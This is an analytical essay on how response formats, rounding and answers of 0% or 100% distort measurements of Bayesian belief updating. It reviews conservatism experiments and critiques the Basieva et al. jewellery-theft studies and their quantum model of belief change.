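The fixed-probability format has some advantages when respondents can answer it properly. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, using simulations and five surveys of 1,147 people. In the simulations, the fixed-probability format needed fewer questions to measure a forecaster's skill, which makes it useful for identifying good forecasters. But these questions usually fix probabilities like 10% or 50%, and someone can be skilled at those and still be unable to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

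## How does the response format change how rational updating looks?

In the early 1960s, a team at the University of Michigan used bags of poker chips to study how well people revise probabilities. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes the simplest version of the task. An experimenter has ten bags of 100 chips each, some mostly red and the others mostly blue, with a split such as 70 to 30. He picks a bag at random and draws chips one at a time, putting each one back before the next draw. After each draw, participants give the probability that the bag is mostly red.

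A red chip is 70/30, or about 2.3, times as likely to come from a mostly red bag as from a mostly blue one, and each blue chip cancels out one red chip. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7/3 raised to the number of red chips minus the number of blue ones. If half the bags are mostly red, and twelve draws produce eight red chips and four blue ones, the odds that the bag is mostly red are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%.

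Five students judged 24 sequences of 20 draws each. Their answers moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. When Bayes' rule justified more than 99.9%, they said between 80% and 90%. Four of the five answered as if the 70–30 bags held at most 56 chips of the main colour. The researchers called this conservatism, meaning that people change their credences less than Bayes' rule requires.

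### Probabilities, spoken odds and a logarithmic scale

The Michigan team suspected that the percentage scale was partly responsible, since people might be reluctant to give answers near its ends. They randomly assigned 15 students to three response formats. One group divided 100 washers between two pegs, another stated odds aloud, and the third moved a pointer along a logarithmic scale of odds.

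The researchers measured conservatism by finding the exponent that each person seemed to apply to the likelihood ratio. The exponent is 1 for a perfect Bayesian and 0 for someone who ignores the evidence. The last column of the table shows each group's answer after four more red chips than blue, calculated from the mix of chips the group seemed to assume was in the bag. The correct answer is 97%.

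| Format | Exponents of the five people | Bag the group seemed to assume | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 washers on two pegs | 0.15–0.31 | 55–45 | 69% |
| Spoken odds | 0.21–0.60 | 56–44 | 72% |
| Pointer on a logarithmic odds scale | 0.17–0.76 | 57–43 | 76% |

People who gave odds were less conservative, but still very conservative. With five people per group, the small gap between the two odds formats could easily be due to chance. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, also found that answers came closest to Bayes' rule when people used a logarithmic odds scale. They reported that conservatism didn't depend on the prior probabilities and decreased when each chip carried less information.

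Reporting odds caused a different problem when the bags were split 60–40. Seven of the ten people in the odds groups reported the ratio of red to blue chips they had seen. After 12 red chips and 8 blue ones, for example, they would say 3 to 2, although the correct odds are about 5 to 1. The researchers left these sessions out of the analysis.

Formats can also change answers when there is no new evidence. In *Odds Versus Probabilities for Categorical Events*, Hazard and Peterson tested 50 people to see whether odds are more extreme than probabilities in a static task. They found a significant difference between the two, which can't come from mistakes in updating because the task involved no updating.

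Edwards describes an experiment in which Phillips paid people according to a logarithmic, quadratic or linear function of their answers. The logarithmic and linear groups were more accurate than an unpaid group, and the quadratic group was less accurate. The linear result is hard to interpret because linear payment rewards exaggeration, which makes people look less conservative even if their beliefs haven't changed.

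### Faulty reasoning or reluctance to give extreme answers?

Two popular explanations of conservatism in the 1960s were that people underestimate the strength of each piece of evidence, and that they judge each piece correctly but fail to multiply the likelihood ratios together. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, proposed instead that people may process evidence well but avoid giving extreme answers.

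He showed 26 students heights drawn from a population of either men or women and asked for the odds on which population it was. The students answered by moving a lever along a logarithmic scale that went up to 1,000,000 to 1, which left plenty of room for extreme answers. The table gives some median answers after a single height, when the prior odds were even.

| Correct odds | Median answer | Correct probability | Median answer as a probability |
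|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 57% | 67% |
| 3.4 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 | 77% | 75% |
| 18 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 | 95% | 87% |
| 120 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 99.2% | 91% |
| 947 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 99.9% | 92% |
| 7,745 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 99.99% | 98% |

Du Charme concluded that people were close to Bayes' rule when the correct odds were within about 10 to 1 either way, and conservative beyond that. Failure to combine evidence can't explain the bottom rows, because people had only one height to consider. The top row may partly reflect rounding. The median answer was exactly 2 to 1 for three heights whose correct odds were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9 to 1, which suggests that people favor whole-number odds much as they favor multiples of ten on a percentage scale.

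He then checked whether people treated the same height differently at different points in a sequence. The likelihood ratio implied by their answers was on average 1.47 times larger when the odds were near even than when they were already extreme. Misjudging heights would not explain this difference, because a given height would then always have the same effect on the odds. After six pieces of evidence for the same hypothesis, a factor of 1.47 each time would make a tenfold difference to the odds.

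In the next part of the experiment, Du Charme told the students that the prior odds were 2, 5, 10 or 100 to 1, and the range in which they updated well moved with the starting odds. From 100 to 1, they revised accurately up to nearly 1,000 to 1, whereas from even odds they had stopped at around 10 to 1 when the evidence justified 120 to 1. They were willing to use large numbers, but not to move far from the odds the experimenter had given them. This complicates the explanation that people are reluctant to give extreme numbers, although that explanation fits the earlier results.

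Du Charme considered that people may be able to absorb only a limited amount of evidence, whether from one observation or several, or that they may be unwilling to report odds far from the experimenter's. He tentatively preferred the second explanation, partly because of what students told him afterwards. But his data fit the first equally well, and the first is a limit on reasoning. His experiments are strong evidence against the simple forms of the two popular explanations, but weaker evidence that conservatism comes only from how people report their odds.

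A second experiment with 29 students, which used the lengths of fictitious fish species, produced almost the same pattern. People again updated well when the odds were within about 10 to 1, whether the two species were easy or hard to tell apart.

Edwards had proposed that in military intelligence and similar work, experts should estimate only the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and let a computer multiply the ratios, because he thought people combine evidence badly. Du Charme thought people combine it well over a limited range, but he still supported the system because it seldom requires anyone to state an extreme number.

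### Asking for a whole distribution

A single number can also leave out information an analyst needs to work out the correct update. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) describes two people who each think there is a 1 in 3 chance of drawing a red ball from an urn. One thinks the urn holds nearly all red or nearly all blue balls, and that blue is more likely. The other expects a mixture with somewhat more blue. If both then see one red ball, the first person should raise their estimate more than the second.

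| Belief about the share of red balls | Chance of red before | Chance of red after one red ball |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.25, 0.5), nearly all one colour | 33% | 71% |
| Beta(2, 4), a mixture | 33% | 43% |

(Howe and colleagues print 0.74 for the first person, but the formula for the mean gives 1.25/1.75, or 0.71.) Both people follow Bayes' rule exactly. An analyst who knows only that someone went from 33% to 60% can't say whether the change was too large or too small, because it is conservative for a person with the first belief and an overreaction for a person with the second.

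Howe and colleagues therefore asked people to draw their beliefs. In the main part of their first experiment, 107 people adjusted eleven bars to show how likely it was that a bag contained 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% red chips, both before seeing any chips and after seeing four red chips and one blue. The researchers then estimated how much weight each person gave to their stated prior, as opposed to a flat prior that treats all eleven proportions as equally likely. They also estimated how many chips each chip the person saw seemed to count for, with a value below 1 meaning conservatism.

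About half of the participants were conservative. About half of all participants gave almost no weight to the prior they had just drawn, and only 18% gave it nearly full weight. Those who neglected their prior were not clearly more or less likely to be conservative.

The results changed when the researchers supplied the prior. In their third experiment, they showed one group a prior that matched the average of the priors people had drawn earlier, and asked another group to draw their own.

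| | Drew their own prior | Saw a prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the prior almost no weight | 43.8% | 26.3% |
| Gave the prior nearly full weight | 23.4% | 41.4% |
| Conservative about the chips | 51.6% | 70.7% |

Researchers may find more conservatism when they give participants a prior than when they ask participants to state their own, even when the average prior is the same.

Zeros are a problem in this method too, because if someone leaves the bar for 80% red at zero, Bayes' rule keeps it there however many red chips she sees. Howe and colleagues added 0.01 to each zero and rescaled the bars, and found similar results without this adjustment. Their model also allows a bar to rise from zero, because its flat prior gives every bar some probability. If a person used zero loosely and later raised that bar, the change could therefore be explained in the model as neglect of her prior.

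But the shape of a person's belief doesn't matter for every kind of question. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* that it doesn't affect the average updated belief when the question is whether one particular thing is true and the evidence has one fixed probability if it is true and another if it is false. Suppose a manager thinks a project's chance of success is either 20% or 60% and finds both equally plausible, so her credence is 40%. A test that is right 80% of the time then predicts success.

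Updating each figure separately turns 20% into 50% and 60% into 86%. The good result also makes the 60% figure more plausible, raising its weight from 50% to 64%. The weighted average is 73%, the same as she would get by updating 40% directly.

The urn is different because the red ball is evidence about the urn's contents, and the person's belief about those contents determines how much one ball reveals about the next. Whether a particular suspect is guilty is usually more like the manager's question. If the analyst knew the person's exact credence and the likelihood ratio, she could check the update without knowing the credence's spread.

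### Uncertainty about the right answer

People may also give moderate answers because they aren't sure how to work out the right one. Enke and Graeber (2023) call this uncertainty "cognitive uncertainty". In their account, which Chan and colleagues summarise, people who are unsure of their reasoning move their answers towards a default. If the default is 50%, they will report probabilities too close to the middle.

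This can make a good Bayesian look very conservative. Suppose a woman correctly raises her credence from 0.4% to 28.7% after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. If each of her answers gives 90% weight to her credence and 10% to a default of 50%, she will report 5.4% before the evidence and 30.8% afterwards. An analyst would conclude that she had treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of only 8.

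A default of 50% can't explain answers of zero, since it moves small probabilities up. People who answer 0% must either have a different default or feel sure enough to ignore the 50% default. The second possibility fits the HRS dementia questions, where people who answered 0% were far more likely than others to call their answer exact.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) apply the idea to the strength of evidence instead of the final answer. They found that people infer too little from signals that are more than 60% accurate and too much from weaker ones. Edwards had similarly reported in 1965 that people overreacted only to very ambiguous evidence.

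Chan and colleagues' own experiment doesn't fit the standard version of the theory. They showed 118 students grids of 100 black and white squares, where each white square stood for a successful project. The students saw some grids for a quarter of a second and others for up to 30 seconds. They estimated the chance that a randomly chosen project was a success, then revised their estimate after seeing the result of a test that was 60% or 80% reliable. They could type any whole percentage.

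Students were more confident in their estimates after the long look, so the theory predicts that their revisions would be closer to Bayes' rule, but they were further from it. Measured against each student's own stated prior, the average revision was 8 percentage points too small after the short look and 12 points too small after the long one.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to a prior when they are surer of it. That is plausible, but every student did the short looks first, so tiredness or boredom could also have contributed. After the long looks, 41 of the 118 students never changed their answers in response to a test.

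The payment rule in this experiment also gave students little reason to avoid the ends of the scale. They earned $3 for an answer within three percentage points of the correct one. If the grid was 90% white and an 80% reliable test predicted success, the correct answer was 97.3%, so someone who typed 100 still earned the $3. Chan and colleagues chose this rule because it is simple, and cite evidence that more complex payment rules can bias answers.

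### How the coding of a zero changes the verdict

None of these studies would help much in judging a person whose starting answer is 0%. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.4% that a colleague leaked a document. The form accepts only whole percentages, so she answers 0%. She then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. Her odds rise from 0.4:99.6 to about 40:100, and she correctly raises her credence to 28.7%.

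The analyst sees only the respondent's 0% and has to decide what prior it stood for. For each prior the analyst might assume, the table compares the respondent's actual answer with the one Bayes' rule predicts. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that would move the respondent from that prior to 28.7%.

| Assumed prior | Predicted answer | How 28.7% looks | Likelihood ratio she seems to have used |
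|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Impossible to justify | None is large enough |
| 0.1% | 9% | A large overreaction | 401 |
| 0.4% (her credence) | 28.7% | Exactly right | 100 |
| 0.5% | 33% | Nearly right | 80 |
| 1% | 50% | Conservative | 40 |

The woman did the same thing in every row. The value used to replace a zero affects how forecasts are scored and pooled, and here it also determines whether she seems irrational and in which direction.

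Coding a zero as the wrong number can also hide a real error. Suppose a man with the same credence, 0.4%, treats the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were 10 instead of 100, much as Du Charme's students underestimated a height with a likelihood ratio of 120. He moves to 3.9%. If he first reported zero and the analyst codes that as 0.04%, Bayes' rule predicts 3.8%, so his updating looks almost perfect.

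The analyst could instead allow any prior that rounds to zero, from 0% to 0.5%, and count every answer from 0% to 33% as consistent with Bayes' rule. This is fair to the woman but makes the test very weak. It can detect an overreaction only if her answer is above 33%, and it can never detect conservatism, because her prior might have been small enough to justify any low answer.

Rounding is a smaller problem for starting answers other than zero. If someone rounds only to the nearest whole percent and says 1%, her credence could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the same evidence should take her to between 33% and 60%. That range is still wide, but it has a lower limit, so an updated answer of 10% would be clear evidence of conservatism. To study people who start near zero, researchers therefore need to use a format that accepts smaller numbers or set the prior themselves.

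### Answers of 0 and 100 in log-odds regressions

Many economists measure updating with a model that David Grether proposed in 1980. Chan and colleagues write it, in effect, as:

log posterior odds = *a* × log likelihood ratio + *b* × log prior odds

Bayes' rule requires both *a* and *b* to be 1. If *a* is below 1, the person reacts too little to the evidence, and if *b* is below 1, she gives too little weight to her prior. The model is popular because a linear regression can estimate both weights at once. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, *a* fell from 0.35 after the short look to 0.24 after the long one, while *b* rose from 0.76 to 0.88.

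The regression can't use answers of 0% or 100%, because their log-odds are infinite. Chan and colleagues dropped these answers, which reduced their sample by 11%, from 2,360 observations to 2,093. Nearly all the losses came from answers given after the test result. Another of their measures is undefined only when the starting answer is 0% or 100%, and only one observation had to be dropped for it.

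Chan and colleagues had already excluded an all-black grid, for which 0% was correct, from this analysis. For the other grids, the correct answers after a test ranged from 5.9% to 97.3%, so no answer of 0% or 100% was exactly right. If most students who gave these answers moved in the direction of the test result, they overreacted to it, and dropping their answers makes the group look more conservative than it was.

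Replacing the extreme answers keeps them in the sample but makes the estimate depend on the replacement. Suppose a student starts at 70%, sees an 80% reliable test predict success, and answers 100%. The correct answer is 90%. In log-odds, she moved 2.7 times as far as she should have if the analyst codes her answer as 99%, and 4.4 times as far if he codes it as 99.9%. Now suppose that nine other students start in the same place and each move half as far as they should. The average weight on the evidence for all ten is then:

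| Treatment of the 100% answer | Average weight on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.50 |
| Coded as 99% | 0.72 |
| Coded as 99.5% | 0.77 |
| Coded as 99.9% | 0.89 |

One extreme answer in ten, slightly below the share that Chan and colleagues dropped, can make the difference between strong conservatism and almost none.

Their main findings, that people revised too little, and by less after the long look, appear in both the regression and the percentage-point measure, which uses all 2,360 answers. But the regression omits some answers, and its weights could be quite different if it included them.

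Dropping answers of 0% and 100% could also distort comparisons between good and bad news. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (Möbius and colleagues, 2022), people who received feedback about their own abilities reacted too little overall, and more to positive feedback than to negative. Both biases were much weaker in a control experiment where the feedback was unrelated to their abilities. In a study like this, if more people go to 100% after good news than to 0% after bad news, dropping those answers removes more of the strong reactions to good news and makes the asymmetry look smaller, while if more people go to 0%, dropping them makes it look larger.

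Researchers can check for this by running the regression several times, once without the extreme answers and then with different replacements for them. When the extreme answer comes after the evidence, they can also measure the error in percentage points. An answer of 100% is then only ten points too high if the correct answer is 90%. This doesn't help with a starting answer of 0%, because the analyst needs a prior to calculate the correct answer. If the analyst takes the zero literally, the calculated answer is also 0%, and the woman who rightly moved to 28.7% appears to have overreacted by 28.7 points.

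## Did participants in the crime-story experiments revise a true zero?

In the experiments by Basieva and colleagues, most participants gave a suspect a 0% chance of being the thief, then raised their estimate to an average of a third or more once they learned he had a motive. If their zeros meant exactly zero, they broke Bayes' rule. The researchers accept that no experiment can distinguish a prior of exactly zero from an extremely low one, so they used a test that a Bayesian should pass either way. Participants failed it by a wide margin, but the failure may come from how the researchers measured one of the four quantities in the test.

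### The missing jewellery

The participants were students at the University of California, Irvine, 57 in the first experiment and 58 in the second. They read a story about John, a children's doctor, his wife Jane, and their children Chad, 11, and Cheryl, 9. The other characters are two neighbours, a cleaner, a gardener and a local burglar. Jane owns a lot of valuable jewellery and often leaves the key in the lock of her jewellery box. One Sunday evening she finds the box empty. She last checked it on Friday evening, and the cleaner and the gardener both came on Saturday morning while the family was out.

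Participants rated how likely each of these nine people was to be the thief, with a tenth entry for anyone else. The software required the ten answers to add up to 100. Participants could enter decimals, but the researchers didn't encourage it.

About half the participants in the first experiment then learned that Chad and a friend had "borrowed" a car and crashed it, and that a mechanic was threatening to tell his family or the police unless Chad paid for the repairs. They rated all the suspects again. The other half read the same story as a "claim about Chad" and gave the probability that it was true. The researchers then told them that Chad had certainly stolen the jewellery and had admitted it, and asked them to rate the claim again. The second experiment was the same except that John had the motive, because he had gambling debts and feared that Jane would divorce him.

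| | Chad, first experiment | John, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share who first gave him exactly 0% | 76% | 78% |
| Average first answer | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Average answer after the motive | 34% | 39% |
| People above 50% after the motive | 5 of 30 | 7 of 28 |
| Average rating of the claim | 40% | 41% |
| Average rating of the claim once people knew he was guilty | 79% | 83% |

Hardly anyone's answer was close to the average of 1.5%, because three-quarters of people said 0% and the rest averaged about 6%. The published tables combine the first answers of both groups, so they don't show exactly how many people revised a zero. But all 30 people who rated Chad twice ended above zero, and at least 17 of them must have started at 0%, even if everyone in the claim group did too. The same reasoning gives at least 16 of the 28 for John.

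The tables leave out three people who still rated the suspect at zero after reading about his motive, because the researchers couldn't calculate a ratio for them. If those three also started at zero, their answers were consistent with a literal probability of zero, which should stay at zero after new evidence.

Random variation between repeated answers can't explain the rise. John had no new motive in the first experiment, and his average stayed at 0.9%, with 87% of people giving him zero both times. The averages for Jane and Cheryl also barely changed. Participants were responding to the motive, but only four of the 58 who rated the suspects twice went above 90%, so the move from zero "to almost complete confidence" described in the paper's conclusion was rare.

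### The test of Bayes' rule

The researchers rearranged Bayes' rule so that each side is a ratio:

P(guilty | motive) / P(guilty) = P(motive | guilty) / P(motive)

The left side is how many times more likely the suspect's guilt becomes when people learn of the motive. The right side is how many times more likely the motive becomes when they learn that he is guilty. The two must be equal whatever the prior is, as long as it isn't exactly zero. Basieva and colleagues thought estimating both would confuse people, so they took the left side from one group and the right side from the other.

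Using the averages, the right side for Chad is 79/40, or about 2, and the left side is 34/1.5, or about 23. A twofold rise would have taken him from 1.5% to only 3%. For John, the right side is about 2 and the left side is about 24.

For the formal test, the researchers calculated a ratio for each person, inverted to avoid dividing by a prior of zero. They compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks everyone's ratios and checks whether one group's tend to be higher. The difference was significant in both experiments (p = 0.000005 and 0.000002), and it remained so (p = 0.006 and 0.004) when they excluded 23 people in each experiment who got at least two of four easy questions about the story wrong.

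The 23 of 55 people who were excluded may not all have been very inattentive. Two of those four questions were about the sex of the cleaner's child, which the story reveals only through the word "her", so some of the 23 may have missed only that detail.

This version of the test heavily penalizes anyone who typed 0. When the prior is zero, the upside-down ratio is zero whatever the posterior, so someone who moved Chad from 0% to 1% counts as just as bad a Bayesian as someone who moved him from 0% to 99%. But if the first person's 0 meant 0.5%, her credence only doubled, which the claim ratings allow.

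### Why shorthand alone doesn't explain the rise

For most participants, reading 0% as a small positive number doesn't remove the violation. If the motive can only double the probability of guilt, a person who ends at 34% must have started at about 17%. Starting lower makes the violation worse. Basieva and colleagues suggest that a zero might stand for a number such as 0.00001, and on their percentage scale, going from that to 34% is a 3.4 million-fold increase.

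When a participant gave six suspects 0%, those zeros could not all have stood for 17%, because the suspects' probabilities have to add up to 100%. The 17% comes from the modal response hypothesis, according to which a person with a vague belief may say 0% when her credence is about that high. Basieva and colleagues describe a common pattern of first answers in which the burglar gets 50%, the cleaner and the gardener 20% each, other people 10%, and the remaining six characters 0%. If each of those six zeros stood for 17%, they would add up to 102%, even without the other suspects.

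So if the 40% and 79% are right, participants did break Bayes' rule, whether or not their zeros were literal.

### What did the 40% measure?

The 40% figure is the weak point. No published reply to the paper seems to make this criticism, so the objection is untested.

P(motive) in the formula should be the probability people gave the story before anyone mentioned it. In the story, an 11-year-old has taken a car with a friend, crashed it, had it repaired and returned, and now owes a mechanic money. This is so specific that someone who had read only that Chad is sociable and likes playing ball would surely have given it far less than 40%.

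The second group gave 40% after reading the whole allegation, which ended with the claim that Jane's jewellery would cover the cost. People don't usually make such detailed allegations for no reason, so it was sensible to take this one as evidence that the story might be true. But the group's 40% is then the probability of the story given that someone has alleged it, which can be hundreds of times higher than its probability before the allegation.

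The first group's answers would be consistent with Bayes' rule if the story were improbable enough. The table keeps the 79% fixed and shows how improbable the story would have to be for a rise to 34% to be exactly right.

| Credence before the motive | Size of the rise to 34% | Prior probability of the story that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (the average answer) | 23-fold | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | 68-fold | 1.2% |
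| 0.1% | 340-fold | 0.23% |
| 0.01% | 3,400-fold | 0.023% |
| 0.00001% | 3.4 million-fold | about 1 in 4 million |

The first few rows are easy to believe for a boy of 11. John's debts are less unusual, but it would still be odd to give a well-regarded doctor a 41% chance of a severe gambling problem before hearing anything about it.

The 79% has the same flaw, because a boy might steal jewellery for many reasons, and few people would have guessed this one without reading the claim. Correcting both numbers would require guesses about each. A neater way is to accept that they describe people who had heard the allegation, and to use the same starting point on the other side of the equation:

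P(guilty | allegation, and it is true) / P(guilty | allegation) = 79/40

The first group's 34% can serve as the numerator on the left side. The denominator is the probability that Chad is guilty once people have heard the allegation but don't know whether it is true, which the experiment didn't measure. The researchers instead used 1.5%, the answer participants gave before they had heard anything about a car. If the right figure was 17%, the answers fit Bayes' rule exactly.

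A rough estimate comes close to that. Suppose a person thinks the claim has a 40% chance of being true, and would put the probability that Chad is guilty at 34% if it is true and 1.5% if it is false. Her overall probability that he is guilty should then be 0.4 × 34% + 0.6 × 1.5%, or 14.5%. The same calculation gives 17% for John, though an exact fit would require 19%.

The remaining discrepancy is clearer in the ratings of the claim. If a person with those beliefs learns that Chad is guilty, she should raise her probability for the claim from 40% to 94%, because the crashed car is the only thing that made him a serious suspect. The second group raised it to 79%. For John, she should raise it to 94%, and the group raised it to 83%. On this reading, participants revised a little less than Bayes' rule requires, rather than far more, which fits the conservatism that psychologists have often found.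 The wording may have contributed, since participants were told that Chad had stolen the jewellery "for some reason", which hints that he might have had a different reason.

These calculations combine averages from different people and assume that a false allegation would leave Chad no more suspicious than before. Researchers could check them by asking the second group to rate the suspects again after reading the claim. If people then gave Chad about 15%, the violation would mostly disappear, but if they still gave him 1.5%, Basieva and colleagues would be right.

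As a different check, the paper proposes asking people how likely the claim would be if each suspect in turn were guilty, instead of asking for its probability directly. Researchers would then combine the ten answers. This would test whether people misjudge the overall probability because it is harder to think about. It probably wouldn't reduce the violation, because people tend to give a higher probability when a question spells out the separate possibilities, and a figure above 40% would permit an even smaller rise in the probability that Chad is guilty. Participants would also still have read the allegation first.

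### How fine a scale would shorthand require?

If the 40% is too high, it matters again whether the zeros were shorthand for very small probabilities. Basieva and colleagues doubt that they were, because they find it "somewhat implausible" that people have such a highly refined scale of probability. This is a fair objection to a probability as small as 0.00001. People do use finer numbers near the ends of the scale, but even superforecasters haven't shown that they can tell 0.1% from 1%.

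But using zero as shorthand doesn't require a fine scale. A participant who types 0 for Chad may have no particular number in mind. She may think only that an 11-year-old wouldn't do this, and that the slight chance that he did isn't worth taking points from the burglar. She only needs to distinguish "very unlikely" from "impossible", which most people can do. In the table above, a zero that stood for 0.5% or 0.1% would be enough.

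The story also gives participants little reason to assign a probability of exactly zero. The theft could have happened at any time between Friday evening and Sunday evening, and the family's absence on Saturday morning covers only a small part of that period. Chad and John lived in the house and could have opened the box whenever Jane was out of the room.

Zeros that appeared only after participants learned of the motive provide further evidence. In a preprint of the paper, Basieva and colleagues report that 38% of the people who rated the suspects twice lowered at least one of them from a positive number to zero. In the second experiment, 11% of participants gave the gardener zero in the first ratings and 22% did in the second. Under Bayes' rule, evidence can reduce a suspect's probability of guilt from a positive number to zero only if that suspect's guilt would have made the evidence impossible.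 John's gambling debts don't prove that the gardener is innocent, and participants probably didn't think they did. More likely, they needed points for John and took them all from someone who now seemed less interesting. If people used zero this loosely in their second ratings, they probably did so in their first.

### Making the answers add up to 100

Psychologists had used murder mysteries to study belief revision since the 1980s, but they let people rate each suspect freely. Mitchell (1990), in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence as a Model of Human Decision Making*, describes a study by Robinson and Hastie (1985) in which people rated the suspects after every clue. Their ratings usually added up to more than 100%, and they tended to change only the rating of the suspect the clue concerned. Robinson and Hastie taught some participants basic probability, but those participants either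 behaved as before or stopped visibly responding to the evidence.

Some participants also gave positive ratings to suspects they had earlier put at zero, which Mitchell calls resuscitation. No resuscitated suspect rose above 10%. Mitchell thinks the response scale, which had a mark every five percentage points, may be the cause. If participants didn't realise they could answer between the marks, they had to round a 2% chance to 0% or 5%, so a small change of mind could look like a revision of zero.

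That can't explain the later experiments, where 22 of 30 people put Chad above 10% after learning of the motive, and 25 of 28 put John above 10%. But the comparison doesn't show that removing the marks led people to make larger revisions from zero, because a strong motive for one suspect is also better evidence than a typical clue in a long mystery.

Van Wallendael and Hastie (1990), in *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes*, looked more closely at whether people who change one suspect's rating also adjust the others. In the first of their three experiments, 40 students chose clues about a murdered banker and typed a rating from 0 to 100 for each suspect after every clue. They knew that exactly one suspect was guilty, so raising one rating should have meant lowering the others. In 48% of the cases where they changed any rating, they made no such compensating change. Most often, they changed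 one suspect's rating and left the rest alone. The figure in the second experiment, with 120 students, was 47%.

Even when one suspect was given an airtight alibi, students didn't ask for fewer clues about the others. Students also fairly often named one suspect as the murderer at 90% while rating another at 80% or 85%. Van Wallendael and Hastie conclude that people probably judge each suspect separately instead of dividing a fixed amount of probability among them. If so, a freely given zero may mean only that no evidence points to the suspect yet.

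People's probabilities also add up to more than 100% when the question doesn't involve a crime. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, asked 115 people for the chances that a student was majoring in each of four subjects, one of which had to be right. Only seven gave answers totaling 100% or less. Riege and Teigen (2013) found in *Additivity neglect in probability estimates* that answers added up correctly more often when people wrote their own numbers in a list than when they marked scales. An eye-tracking study by Riege, Sulutvedt and Teigen, *Format dependent probabilities*, suggests why. People writing numbers looked back and forth between the options more, as if comparing them, while people using scales seemed to consider each option alone.

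Basieva and colleagues made comparison compulsory by rejecting any set of answers that didn't total 100. This had a clear benefit. If Chad's rise to 34% had come from the other suspects in proportion to their first ratings, as Bayes' rule requires when the motive says nothing about which of them is guilty, each would have kept about 67% of what they had. The averages in the first experiment are close to that:

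| Suspect | First average | Average if everyone lost the same proportion | Actual second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 28% | 19% | 16% |
| Burglar | 24% | 16% | 17% |
| Gardener | 22% | 15% | 14% |
| Matt, a neighbour | 11% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Mary, a neighbour | 5.7% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Anyone else | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

Individual participants were less orderly. Besides the 38% who reduced a suspect to zero, 44% left at least one rating unchanged, according to the preprint. But as a group, participants adjusted their ratings of the other suspects far more sensibly than people usually do when nothing requires them to.

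The rule that answers must total 100 probably also increased the number of zeros. Suppose someone first thinks of 50, 20, 20 and 10 for four characters, which already adds up to 100. To give each of the other six characters 1%, she has to take six points from those four, and will probably end up with numbers like 47 and 18. Typing six zeros is much easier. The experiments can't show how many zeros the rule added, because everyone had to follow it.

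A simple experiment could test whether people gave Chad zero because their entries had to add up to a set total. One group would fill in the ten entries with that rule, and another group would fill in the same entries without it. If far fewer people in the second group gave Chad zero, many of the original zeros came from the rule.

### A quantum account of the jump

Basieva and colleagues argue that people's beliefs may change according to the probability rules of quantum theory, which the Quantum Sequential Sampler also uses. In their model, an arrow of length 1 represents a person's beliefs, in a space with one direction for each suspect. The probability that a suspect is guilty is the square of the arrow's coordinate in that suspect's direction.

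The paper gives an example with three suspects, shown here with specific numbers. A detective divides his belief equally between the first two and gives the third no chance. His arrow is (0.71, 0.71, 0), and squaring the coordinates gives 50%, 50% and 0%. New evidence is also a direction in this space. In this example, it lies halfway between the second and third suspects, at (0, 0.71, 0.71).

When the detective accepts the evidence, the model projects his arrow onto that direction, much as a stick casts a shadow on a line. The projection is (0, 0.35, 0.35), with length 0.5. Stretching it back to length 1 gives (0, 0.71, 0.71), so the probabilities are now 0%, 50% and 50%, and the third suspect's has risen from zero in one step.

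Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. The quantum rule can, because the evidence can lie at an angle to the directions that represent the suspects. Basieva and colleagues interpret this as a change of perspective, in which people who learn that John gambles stop seeing him as a respectable doctor and start to see a man whose weakness threatens his marriage.

In this example, the detective's earlier opinion doesn't affect where he ends up. If he had started with 98% on the first suspect and 2% on the second, he would still finish at 0%, 50% and 50%, because anything projected onto a line ends up on that line. His earlier opinion affects only how likely he was to accept the evidence. That probability is the squared length of the shadow, and it would fall from 25% to 1%.

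For the theft, the researchers built a simplified model in which Chad's probability rises from 0% to 65%, and a fuller one with all ten entries. They chose the direction of the evidence in the fuller model to reproduce the participants' average second ratings, so the match is guaranteed and isn't evidence for the theory. They present the simplified model only as an "existence proof" that quantum rules can produce such jumps, and they grant that the theory can allow "most mappings from a prior to a posterior distribution". They list other kinds of data that the theory can't fit. However, it would have fitted a rise to 5% or 95% equally well, so it doesn't explain why Chad's rating rose to 34%.

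The claim ratings allow a stricter test because the researchers didn't use them to choose the direction. The paper doesn't report the fuller model's predictions for these ratings, but they can be calculated from its equations. The ratings should start at about 77% and fall to 34% when people learn that Chad is guilty, but participants' ratings started at 40% and rose to 79%. The model predicts a fall because, when the evidence is a single direction, it makes the probability of the motive given guilt equal to the probability of guilt given the motive. Representing the evidence as a plane or a larger space would remove this restriction and might improve the predictions, but it would also give the model more freedom to fit any result.

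The simplified model has a different problem because it sets Chad's prior to exactly zero. People in the claim group learned that Chad was the thief. Projecting an arrow with no component in Chad's direction onto that direction leaves an arrow of length zero, which can't be rescaled to length 1. Basieva and colleagues therefore calculate that the claim has zero probability given his guilt, whereas participants rated it at 79%. So the quantum rule can raise a suspect's probability from zero after evidence about his motive, but like Bayes' rule, it fails when someone learns for certain that a suspect with zero probability did it.

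*Quantum Cognition* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2022) suggests that quantum models might be useful in cases such as those where making one judgement changes the state of mind behind the next. The theft experiments can't test for this effect, because everyone rated the suspects before hearing about the motive. A version in which half the participants skipped the first rating could show whether committing to a zero affects people's final ratings.

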